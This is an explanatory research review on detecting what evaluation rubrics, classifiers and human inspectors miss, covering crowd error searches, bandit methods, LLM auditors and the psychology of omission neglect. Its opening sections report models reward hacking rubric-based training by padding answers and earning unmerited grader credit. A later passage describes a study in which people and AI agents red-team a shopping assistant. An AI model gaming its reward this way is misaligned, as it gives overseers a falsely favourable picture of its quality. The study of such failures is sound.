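Comparing two answers also cannot reveal a fault they share. If both answers to a question about a baby's fever omit when to call a doctor, comparing them won't produce a criterion for including it. *RubricArmor* (2026) raises a related objection, that rubrics that change during training adapt only to behaviour the model has already produced. For example, the research system DR Tulu adds penalties as new kinds of gaming appear, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

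*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) searches for omissions before training begins. One language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion in the rubric. A second, which sees the question and the answer but not the rubric, points out what a good answer would still need. A third turns relevant omissions into new criteria. This could catch the missing advice about calling a doctor, because the second model relies on neither the rubric nor a better answer for comparison. The full method also generates deliberately poor answers and removes misleading criteria. Its scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9% more closely than the best competing method's did, but this headline result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the search for omissions.

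### Who notices when the scores look good?

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions and then asked three leading language models to compare its answers with those from before training. When these judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The same judges made both comparisons, so they could recognise the decline, but the rubric didn't cover it.

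On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics made this outcome likely, because 90.2% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

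Grading the criteria more carefully helps prevent a model from getting credit for criteria it hasn't met, which is a different problem from leaving criteria out. With a weak grader, the model learned to get this false credit, and by the end of the medical run, all three judges rejected 65% of the criteria the grader had newly credited. A stronger grader reduced this to around 15–21% and roughly halved the decline in overall quality, but judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model.

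Missing criteria may not be the whole explanation. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a trained model responded to "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria physicians wrote for that case. A judge without a rubric again preferred the untrained model. When the researchers kept the same training criteria and changed only how they combined them into a score, the new model's reply was half as long and met both physician criteria. In a plain weighted sum, many minor points can outweigh the most important one, so even a complete list can produce a bad answer. Mahmoud's team likewise describes its evidence as correlational, and it ran each training set-up only once, so chance in training may have affected the results.

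The timing of the check matters too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that gaming starts late in training, and it tracks the gap between the reward and a separate measure of quality throughout. To reduce gaming, it leaves out a random share of the criteria at each step, which makes a fixed list harder to exploit but cannot add a criterion nobody wrote. To find missing criteria, doctors could read pairs of answers from before and after training, without seeing the rubric or the scores, and explain which they would rather give a patient. They might still overlook advice that is missing from both answers.

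## Can people find the cases a model gets confidently wrong?

Doctors who compare a model's answers from before and after training judge cases that someone else chose. To find a confident error, a person first has to pick out the right case, and the model's scores don't help with that. Researchers have tried paying people to search for such errors, and have tried helping searchers with algorithms that suggest where to look and with explanations of the model's predictions.

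### Paying people to beat the model

Attenberg and colleagues built a game called Beat the Machine, in which crowd workers submitted web pages they expected a filter to misjudge. One filter looked for hate speech and another for adult content. The researchers had to redesign the game three times.

In the first version, workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each page the filter got wrong. Trusted judges had to read the pages first, which took anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, so workers couldn't tell whether they were playing well.

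The second version showed the filter's verdict immediately. Workers found that the easiest way to earn money was to submit innocent pages that the filter flagged as hateful, but the researchers mainly wanted hateful pages that the filter let through. Some workers also cheated by submitting random pages and claiming that the filter was wrong about all of them.

The third version split the game into two tasks, one for each kind of mistake. If a worker looking for missed hate speech submitted a page that the filter had clearly flagged, the program could reject it at once. In the final version, pay rose with the filter's confidence in its wrong answer. A hateful page that the filter passed with nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents, and one it passed with 75% confidence earned less. Workers also received a small bonus for pages that the filter got right with low confidence.

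In this version, the model misclassified 27% of the pages submitted to the hate-speech game, compared with 9% of pages in a sample that students checked. For adult content, it misclassified over 25% of the submitted pages and 16% of the sample.

If one web page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the filter correctly classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages, a plain random sample would contain one missed hateful page in every 20,000, and almost any other method would look good by comparison. The researchers instead divided the filter's scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each. Most web pages get a score that clearly marks them as harmless, so this sample contained far more uncertain cases, and therefore more errors, than a random one.

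Sampling only the most uncertain pages could have raised the 9% further, but it would have found only low-confidence errors. The filter's confidence in its mistakes is therefore more informative than the number of mistakes each method found. A quarter of the errors workers found were pages the filter had passed with 100% confidence, or roughly one in every 15 hate-speech submissions. Most errors in the students' sample were borderline cases.

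However, the two methods took different amounts of effort. Workers could see how the filter classified a page before deciding whether to submit it, so the 27% leaves out pages they tried and dropped. Attenberg's team also reports errors per page, not per hour or per dollar.

To find out whether the errors the workers had found were isolated cases, the researchers trained a new model on some of them and tested it on others. The new model did well, so the errors must have followed patterns. But it did poorly on the errors from the students' sample, and a model trained on the students' errors did poorly on the workers', so the two methods were finding different kinds of mistakes.

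### Letting a program choose what to label

If confident errors follow patterns, one error can point to others nearby. The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses this to reduce the person's job to supplying labels:

1. The program collects the cases that the model has put in one chosen class with a confidence above a threshold.
2. It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence, and gives each group a short description.
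3. It asks for the true label of one random case from each group.
4. It then keeps choosing the group with the highest score, which is the average reward from that group so far plus a bonus for groups it has seldom tried. A confident error earns one point, minus a charge for the label.

This is a bandit method, like the median elimination that exploratory machine learning uses, except that each group gradually runs out of errors. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on black dogs and on cats of other colours, then searched the pictures that the model labelled "cat" for errors. The program used many labels on groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs and few on white cats, which the model mostly got right.

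The experiments apparently used the datasets' stored labels in place of a person, so they test the search and not human ability. The threshold for calling a prediction "confident" was also low, at only 65%. The program can find only errors already in its pool of cases, whereas players of Beat the Machine could search the whole web.

A method that earns a point for every error will also keep returning to a place where it has already found some. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the tenth white chihuahua then counts as much as the first brown dog. They also point out that five nearly identical errors reveal less about the extent of a problem than five varied ones, and that an error on a rare kind of case counts as much as one on a common kind. They propose a different measure:

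value of the errors found = sum over all cases x of (confidence in x) × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

Suppose the pool has 100 chihuahuas and 100 spaniels, and the model labels them all "cat" with 90% confidence. Two dogs of the same breed have a similarity of 0.8, and two of different breeds have a similarity of 0. The first chihuahua is worth about 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72. A second chihuahua adds almost nothing, but the first spaniel adds another 72.

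Bansal and Weld's program multiplies each case's estimated probability of being an error by the value it would add, then chooses the case with the highest result. On four datasets, it scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit, partly because the bandit is designed for a different goal. Even labelling the least confident cases in the pool scored higher than the bandit on this measure. A better comparison is with a hypothetical program given the location of every error. Bansal and Weld's program achieved 48% to 74% of that program's score.

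One of these datasets again consisted of cats and dogs, this time with black cats missing from the training pictures. The bandit's first five finds were mostly similar-looking tabbies near a cage, while the new method's were more varied. Since tabbies aren't black, the bandit had apparently found a fault that the researchers hadn't planted. The new measure also has a weakness, because it gives credit for every case that resembles a known error, including cases the model gets right.

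Both programs look for clusters. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021) argue in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets* that such programs will miss errors scattered thinly among correct predictions. Their method examines every confident prediction. For each one, it finds the most similar pictures in two ways, first by the model's internal features and then by the nouns people use to describe them. If the two results disagree, the prediction is suspect. For example, a model that had seen no aeroplanes in training labelled one "bird" with 99.9% confidence, but people's descriptions would place the picture among other aeroplanes. The method requires someone to describe every picture in the pool. The researchers avoided this work by using captions that five people per picture had already written.

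### Showing people what the model relies on

Workers in Beat the Machine had to guess what would fool the filter, but *Contradict the Machine* (Vandenhof and Law, 2019) gives workers a hint. Its program first approximates the model's confident predictions with simple rules, such as "if a film review contains 'best' and does not contain 'bad', it is positive". It then shows a worker a review that fits the rule. If the review is negative, the worker has found a confident error. If it is positive, the worker tries to rewrite it so that it becomes negative but still fits the rule, for example by adding that the best part of the film was the end credits.

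Workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site tried this with film reviews, food reviews and text messages. After subtracting the cost of the workers' actions, the method scored 67.5%, 32.1% and 68.5% higher than Lakkaraju's bandit. Workers found a substantial share of the errors by rewriting cases, which a program that only selects existing cases cannot do. Showing workers the rules improved results greatly on the food reviews and text messages, but not much on the film reviews, where the rules matched the model poorly. Choosing which rules to show at random worked about as well as choosing them with a bandit.

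An invented review may be unlike any the model will process in use, yet it counts as much as a common error, which is Bansal and Weld's objection to counting rare cases equally. Rewriting also suits text better than pictures. *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (Aroyo and Paritosh, 2021) describes a Google contest in which people instead searched an existing collection of photographs. A photograph scored points if human raters disagreed with the average prediction of several models.

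*What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents Scalpel-HS, a program that compares what a model used with what it should have used. Suppose a model labels a picture of a kitchen "conference room". One group of workers sees a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction and names the objects there, such as a chair and the ceiling. Another group rates which objects matter for recognising the room, such as the oven and the sink. The comparison produces a short description of the fault, for example that the model overlooks ovens and so mistakes kitchens for conference rooms. The program then flags other confident predictions in the same group of similar pictures.

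The researchers created faults on purpose, for instance by removing kitchen pictures with ovens from the training data. With 300 pictures annotated from each of two collections, Scalpel-HS found over 60% of the confident errors in one and 42% in the other. Its F1 score was 31% higher than the bandit's, although in one of eight comparisons the bandit found a larger share of the errors.

The workers mainly helped to avoid false leads. Compared with a version that used no people, the full system improved precision (the share of flagged pictures that were errors) by 26% and the share of errors found by 10%. The list of what the model should know accounted for only about 5% of each. That task was also an easy test of people's ability to notice omissions, because another program had already listed the objects in each picture and workers mostly rated that list and added anything it had missed.

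### Explanations and unsuspected faults

Heat maps are one technique for explaining a model's predictions. Their supporters often show that they can expose a fault, such as a model recognising wolves by the snow behind them. In these demonstrations, the researchers usually know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested people who did not know what fault to look for.

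Researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Some models were sound, while others relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had added to the training pictures. The researchers warned half of the participants about such signals. The table gives the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

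| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential pixels | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influence of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less willing to recommend a faulty model, but no group clearly rejected it. Training pictures made people equally doubtful about the sound model, so they did not help people tell the two apart. The only group that rejected the faulty model had both a warning and an explanation based on named concepts. That technique measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses, so it is good for checking a suspicion, but the user must already have one.

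The researchers found the same pattern when they compared explanations by computer. They added a hospital's tag to X-rays of the youngest children's hands, and a model learned to estimate age from the tag. When they explained its prediction for a tagged X-ray, the most influential pixels included the tag. Explanations of untagged X-rays showed no clear sign of a problem. The same techniques also often highlighted the tag in models that didn't use it, so a careful auditor might reject a sound model. A blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

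*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unsuspected faults. Its approach involves comparing explanations from faulty and sound models, but someone auditing a single model usually has no sound version to compare it with.

### Guessing a pattern from a group of errors

People can also help after errors have been found. A program groups similar errors, and a person describes what those in each group have in common. A company might learn this way that its model misses stop signs in snow, and then collect more pictures of snowy roads.

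In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) checked whether such descriptions are true. They showed 15 computer-science students groups of 20 pictures in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students wrote 180 descriptions of where the model does badly. For each description, the researchers looked for new pictures that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below the average for that object.

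Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures to check, 51% were correct. Students' descriptions were correct 35% of the time when they saw randomly chosen errors, 49% with a grouping program called PlaneSpot, and 73% with another called Domino. Only Domino was significantly better than random errors.

A student's description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the pictures in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions based on the two programs. The programs search for errors, so they can pick out 20 failures in snow even if the model does well on thousands of other snowy pictures. The students first saw 40 random pictures of each object, including successes, but they couldn't look up more pictures that fitted their descriptions.

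The students also disagreed with one another. Three students described each group, and all three agreed on only 25% of the groups. For 30%, they gave three different descriptions. This disagreement could be useful if a team treats the descriptions as competing guesses and tests each on new pictures, especially ones likely to prove it wrong. A person working alone who skips that test has a substantial chance of acting on a false pattern.

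### Audits by language models and mixed teams

Language models can also guess at patterns and write new test cases. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, people and GPT-3.5 each looked at confident errors that smaller models had made on text. They suggested a cause for each error and another possible weakness, then wrote examples of both for retraining. Retraining on the people's examples reduced confident errors by 15.78% on average, compared with 22.37% for GPT-3.5's examples. People did better on some of the tasks that were more familiar to them. The researchers had only indirect evidence of which weaknesses they had repaired, because they measured the drop in errors but had no list of the models' blind spots.

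People also did worse than language models in a very small test in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026). They identified none of the 15 cases in which the stated reasoning in a debate between language models was unfaithful. Six older language models identified an average of six, and the best identified nine.

Current models are much stronger. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested GPT-6 Astra on models that predict whether a stroke patient will die or become dependent on others. They trained eight models on data from a large medical trial and made 24 copies, each with one planted fault. Some faults lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients, so that a risk of 50% would become 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or added an implausible jump at some age or blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra could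 send invented patients to a model and see its predictions, but it could not see the model's code or the patients' outcomes. Liu and Yang asked it to list problems but did not tell it that any had been planted.

It audited each model three times and found the planted fault in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models, typically in about 16 minutes. A program the researchers wrote found all 24 faults, but they had designed it for those three kinds.

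GPT-6 Astra reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports, about 11 per audit, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described real irregularities that were too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed 601 unexpected relationships from the unaltered models, such as a link between two symptoms and a worse outcome. Only 11% held for later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Someone would have to check every report before acting on it.

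The audit was also limited because GPT-6 Astra could vary only the 25 facts that the models used as inputs. If patients' outcomes also depended on something the trial never recorded, no set of queries could have revealed it, even if a stronger language model had chosen them.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to find prompts that made a shopping assistant give harmful or misleading answers. Each person worked once alone and once with a set of AI agents, which suggested prompts, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and each person tried a wider range of attacks.

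The suggestions also influenced what people tried next, and sometimes led them to try a narrower range of things. People often accepted the agents' assessments and reports with few changes. If many auditors use the same agents, their audits may become more alike, even as each audit covers more of the assistant's behaviour. Four professionals who reviewed the results said they needed to know how much of that behaviour the audits had covered, as well as which failures the audits had found.

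### How many errors are left?

Finding 20 errors doesn't reveal whether there are 25 in total or 2,000. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later catch more. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, they infer that the second catch contains about half of all the fish. Researchers can also apply this method, called capture-recapture, to the errors that two auditors find.

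Suppose one auditor finds 20 errors and another finds 15, with 10 in common.

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 25 different errors, so the estimate is that about five remain.

The calculation assumes that the second auditor is no more likely to find an error the first auditor found than one the first auditor missed. Suppose there are 60 errors, but 30 of them would show up only on a scan that nobody has performed. The auditors could still find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common. The estimate would then be 30 errors in total, which leaves five to find, when 35 actually remain.

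The estimate can be far too low even if each auditor has some chance of finding every error. Let *p* and *q* be the two auditors' chances of finding a particular error. If they work separately, then on average

estimated total ≈ true total × (average of *p* × average of *q*) / average of (*p* × *q*)

When the same errors are easy for both auditors, the bottom of the fraction is larger than the top, even if the auditors never spoke to each other. For example, suppose there are 100 errors, and each auditor has a 70% chance of finding each of 20 obvious ones and a 5% chance of finding each of the other 80. Each auditor finds about 18, with about 10 in common, which gives an estimate of 32 errors instead of 100.

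The stroke audits provide a real example. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times for its planted fault. It found the same 23 faults in every round and missed the same one. If we treat two of the rounds as two auditors, the estimated total is 23 × 23 / 23 = 23 faults, which leaves none to find, but there were 24. Running the same auditor again added no information about the fault it had missed.

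Using very different auditors reduces this problem but can cause the opposite one. Workers in Beat the Machine and students checking a sample found different kinds of errors. If two such groups found 20 and 15 errors with only one in common, the estimated total would be 300. That might be right, or the overlap might be small because the groups were looking in different places.

Planting faults avoids this problem because the researchers know how many there are, so Liu and Yang could report that GPT-6 Astra found 96% of the planted faults. But that figure applies only to the kinds of fault the researchers thought to plant. Beat the Machine and the study by Johnson's team used naturally occurring errors, which are more realistic, but neither could measure what share of all such errors people had found.

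A random sample of confident predictions can put an upper bound on how many are wrong, without relying on anyone's skill at searching for errors. If 300 randomly chosen predictions all turn out to be right, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the sample size). Among 100,000 confident predictions, there could still be up to about 1,000 errors. Rarer errors require much larger samples, and ruling out a rate of one missed hateful page in 20,000 would take about 60,000 labels. The labels also have to come from someone who can recognise the right answer, unlike the clinic staff who wrote "A" for every patient.

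## Why do people overlook what is missing?

Two people can search a model for errors and miss the same ones, because nothing in front of them shows what they missed. Psychologists began studying this decades ago by giving people an incomplete list or half of a story and checking whether they allowed for the rest. The researchers knew what they had left out, so they could measure how much people overlooked, which is rarely possible with a real model.

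### A car that won't start

In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe experiments they first published in 1978. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes, to show why a car might not start. The tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh labelled "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

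Two more groups of students saw a diagram with three of the six main branches missing. Their instructions said that the branches shown probably did not cover every possibility.

Students with the full diagram attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Students whose diagram lacked the first three branches should therefore have put the sum of these, about 46.8%, under "all other problems", but they put only 14.0% there.

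The table also includes professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The third column shows what "other" would be if people forgot the missing causes entirely and scaled up the remaining answers to total 100%.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" if they forgot the missing causes | "Other" they gave | "Other" if they allowed for them fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
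| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group answered almost as if the missing causes did not exist. Of the 39 percentage points that belonged to the missing branches, they moved only about six to "other". The second group moved 15 of 53.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. In their data, though, the mechanics did somewhat better, moving about 41% of the missing points to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same diagram. This difference is uncertain because only 16 mechanics saw the shortened diagram and 13 saw the full one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust completely.

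These experiments compare the groups' answers with each other, not with how often cars really fail to start. In a second experiment, people with a shortened diagram also judged starting failures of any kind less likely. A clinic with a short list of what its model might be missing could similarly underestimate how often the model will be wrong.

### Forgetting, filing and trusting

Slovic's team attributes the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In another of their studies, people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes did, though strokes killed about 11 times as many. The two newspapers the researchers checked had published about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease.

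Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested availability against two other explanations. One is ambiguity about what each branch covers. A student might think of a faulty ignition wire but count it as a battery problem, and so not have forgotten it. The other is credibility, since people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included all the important causes. To separate the explanations, Russo and Kolzow varied how believable the cover story was and, separately, had people come up with causes themselves.

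Each explanation suggests a different problem for people inspecting a model. If people don't think of a cause, a reminder might help. But a doctor who trusts the clinic's software may never look for what is missing, because she assumes its designers already considered the obvious tests.

### Lists that people write themselves

In the car experiments, the researchers supplied the list. Asking a doctor to suggest new features is closer to what psychologists call act generation, in which people list possible actions before choosing one. *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) studied how well people do this. According to *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a report from the same line of research, college students in several studies rarely listed all the actions worth considering. In one of those studies, substantial payments improved neither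 the number nor the quality of the students' suggestions.

If the students were just not trying hard enough, the payments should have helped. Players of Beat the Machine also earned money for results, but they could try one web page after another and see how the filter classified each one. A person writing a list gets no such feedback, and may just go over the same ideas again when trying harder.

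Many professionals have to think of explanations for what they observe. In *Memory Constraints on Hypothesis Generation and Decision Making*, Thomas, Dougherty and Buttaccio (2014) give the examples of medicine, intelligence analysis, auditing and fault detection in nuclear power plants. Psychologists often model this process as a search of memory, in which the present case brings similar past cases to mind. In this model, a doctor who has never seen a disease, or last saw it 20 years ago, is unlikely to suggest a test for it.

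People are also poor at judging whether a list is complete. In the car experiments, removing large sections of the diagram had little effect on how complete people thought it was. In general, high confidence is a weak guide to accuracy. When Slovic's team asked which of two causes of death was more common, people who gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answer was right were correct 73% of the time, rather than the 99% those odds imply.

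### Half the arguments

In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked what happens when people have no hint that anything is missing. They recruited 1,261 people in the United States to read about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school.

One group of 252 people read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. A second group of 503 read only the arguments for merging and the neutral fact, and a third group of 506 read only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral fact. The table shows what each group recommended and what share of other people its members expected to agree with them.

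| What people read | Recommended merging | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 55% | 62% |
| Arguments for merging | 88% | 68% |
| Arguments for staying separate | 23% | 65% |

People who had read only one side and people who had read both rated their information equally adequate. The estimated difference was zero on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of error of about 0.02. The two groups also felt equally competent to decide, but those who had read only one side were more confident in their recommendation (71 out of 100, compared with 65).

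The researchers then showed the missing arguments to about half of the people who had read only one side. They expected these people to keep their first opinion, and roughly two thirds did. But enough changed their minds that 52% of them now recommended merging, close to the 55% among people who had read everything from the start. The group's confidence fell from 71 to 67. So people who don't notice a gap may still make good use of the missing information once they get it, at least on a made-up question about which they have no strong views.

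The participants had no reason to suspect that half the arguments were missing. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this as a limitation, but reply that people in real situations often have no way of knowing either. The car experiments partly address this limitation, because their instructions warned people that the list was probably incomplete, and people still failed to account for most of the probability of the missing items.

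The measure of adequacy was also broad. It combined five qualities, including relevance and trustworthiness, and a one-sided article can have both. However, when people were asked separately whether they understood enough of the key details, every group gave similar scores, around two thirds of the maximum. All the groups said they still had some questions, but people who had read half the arguments didn't report noticeably more questions than people who had read them all.

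### Knowing more than one can tell

A doctor may also use the right cue without being able to name it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and researchers call such knowledge tacit. The emergency doctors described earlier might have been unable to name the extra information in their decisions.

One way around this is to study what experts do instead of asking them to explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach in maths tutoring. GPT-4o read 320 conversations in which a child made a mistake, along with replies written by novice tutors and expert teachers, and wrote a guide to how the experts responded. The researchers compared this guide with a three-step one that an earlier team had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

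They then gave different guides to groups of 85 to 99 people who had never tutored maths, and asked them to reply to new mistakes. GPT-4o rated each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

| Guide the novices received | Gap below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's, without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
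| GPT-4o's, from conversations but limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| From interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's, from conversations, any number of steps | −0.09 |

With the last guide, novices scored about as well as the experts. Scores were 0.52 points higher than with the interview guide, mainly because scores for caring were 0.82 points higher. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

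The paper's title overstates this evidence. In GPT-4o's guide, tutors were to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, an easy instruction to follow. The interview guide also included encouraging the student, but only as one of ten strategies. The experts had therefore already put this part of their knowledge into words, and GPT-4o made it more prominent. A guide limited to three steps did not have this advantage, so some of the benefit may come from the format.

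Another comparison gives better evidence that GPT-4o learned something specific to maths tutoring. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, they were rated 0.4 and 0.6 points more useful with its own guide than with two sets of general teaching tips. The overall scores were about the same, because replies written with the general tips scored well on caring. These ratings also came from GPT-4o, and its usefulness ratings agreed only moderately with those of experienced tutors (a rank correlation of 0.54). With a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, the extracted guide was no better than no guide.

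The method also can't find cues that are missing from the record. If a teacher simplified a question because the child sounded tired, the transcript would contain the simpler question but not the child's tone of voice. GPT-4o might work out that something had influenced the teacher, but it would have to guess what. Studying experts' past decisions may therefore help most with finding unnoticed patterns in data a clinic already has.

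### Prompts and imagined failures

The simplest remedy is to ask about one category at a time, such as a patient's medicines, home life and family history. The car experiments support this indirectly. Students attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, ignition and mischief when the diagram named them, but only 14% to "other" when it didn't, even though "other" then had to cover those three and everything else. But a longer list may also look more complete, so people could give even less thought to whatever it leaves out.

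Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, predicts a similar benefit from detail. People should judge "a car accident, a fall or any other accident" to be more likely than "an accident", although the two mean the same thing. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski found no evidence for this prediction in their own experiments. They tested the idea that people interpret a category narrowly, by thinking of its typical members. If people do this, a question about "medicines" might make a doctor think of common prescriptions but not of testosterone, which mattered for the emergency patient in the earlier example. The designer would then need to know enough to write narrower questions.

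Past omissions are one source of such questions. Slovic and colleagues list things that experts have overlooked when assessing risks, including human error, slow cumulative harm and single events that disable several safety systems at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran close together. A clinic could keep a similar list of the information its earlier models lacked. The list describes experts' mistakes, and Slovic's team did not test whether using it prevents them.

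People also do better when a well-informed person supplies the ideas. In *Effects of Hypothesis Generation on Hypothesis Testing in Rule-Discovery Tasks*, 108 students had to work out hidden rules. Before starting, some came up with possible explanations themselves, some received them from other students or the experimenter, and some had none. Students who received the experimenter's explanations did significantly better than all the others. But an experimenter presumably has a good idea of what the rule might be, and a clinic may have nobody in that position.

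Another remedy is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down why. A clinic's staff might imagine that they had withdrawn their model a year from now because it kept missing a disease, and then list what information it could have lacked. Hirt describes a consistent finding that people who imagine or explain how an outcome could happen then judge it more likely. A premortem should therefore make staff take the possibility of failure more seriously, which may reduce their confidence somewhat. But that alone wouldn't lead them to the right missing feature, and they might become too sure of the first explanation they wrote down, since explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely even when the explanation is wrong.

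### Separate lists from different people

In the school experiment, the two one-sided groups together had all seven points, although no single person had them all. Combining what people know can fill gaps that none of them would notice alone, but whether it does depends on who they are and whether they think separately.

Suppose a clinic's model lacks two useful features. A heart specialist has a 50% chance of naming the first and a 5% chance of naming the second, and the chances are reversed for a lung specialist. If six heart specialists write separate lists, there is a 98% chance that at least one names the first feature but only a 26% chance that any of them names the second. A group of three heart specialists and three lung specialists has an 89% chance of naming each feature and about an 80% chance of naming both.

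If the six heart specialists talked first and all copied the first speaker's list, their chance of finding the first feature would fall from 98% to 50%. Real discussions are rarely that one-sided, and some prompt ideas that nobody would have had alone. Writing lists first and discussing them afterwards keeps the benefits of both independent thinking and discussion. The auditors described earlier who worked with AI agents had a similar problem, because the agents' suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried.

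The calculation assumes that someone has at least a small chance of suggesting each feature. If every doctor trained before a test existed, and none has heard of it since, asking more of them won't help. A more varied group will also suggest more features that turn out to be useless, and the clinic has to pay to evaluate them.

### Students, mechanics and model inspectors

The laboratory tasks differ from inspecting a model in ways that could make people look worse or better at noticing what is missing. Most participants in the car and school experiments estimated percentages or made a recommendation, and nobody asked them what was missing. A student who gave "other" too low a percentage might still have named the ignition if asked directly. People inspecting a model can also look at its mistakes, while the students had no broken car to examine. Non-expert workers in the Flock and AdaFlock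 studies named useful features when they compared cases from opposite classes.

That advantage disappears when people can't see the model's mistakes. At the clinic where staff wrote "A" for every patient, a doctor who reviews the model's predictions is much like someone who has read only one side of the school's dilemma. In the dog-breed study described earlier, people inspecting real models also clearly rejected the faulty ones only after a warning.

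The branches missing in the laboratory experiments were also large and familiar. They accounted for roughly 40% to 50% of starting failures, and every mechanic knew that cars have an ignition system. The experiments therefore measured how often people fail to think of something they already know. A feature that nobody at a clinic has heard of would be harder to find, and experience with the existing records might not help.

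## What harm can the information people supply do?

If the clinic's doctors overlook a useful test, the model stays as inaccurate as it was. If they supply misleading information, the model can get worse, and the mistake may cause problems again with every new patient. Even a true statement can do damage if the program counts it twice or gives it too much weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

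Many systems show people what a model has learned and then ask for comments. Suppose a program finds that reviews containing "buy this" tend to have high ratings, and asks a person whether the phrase is a useful feature. The person may agree because they know about reviews, or because they have just seen the program's estimate. If the estimate swayed them and the program treats their answer as independent evidence, it counts the same data twice and gives too much weight to a pattern that may be due to chance.

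Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017), in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*, correct for this with a user model, an assumption about how the person arrived at the answer. They assume that the person started from the probability on the screen and used Bayes' theorem to combine it with what they already knew. The program can then divide out the effect of the display:

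strength of the person's own evidence = odds of the person's answer / odds on the screen

The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose the screen shows a 70% chance that "buy this" is relevant (odds of 2.33), and the person answers 77% (odds of 3.35). The person's own evidence multiplies the odds by about 1.43, so the program's corrected estimate rises to 77%. A program that treated the answer as independent would multiply 2.33 by 3.35 and get 89%. If the person repeated the 70%, the corrected estimate would not change, but the uncorrected one would rise to 84%.

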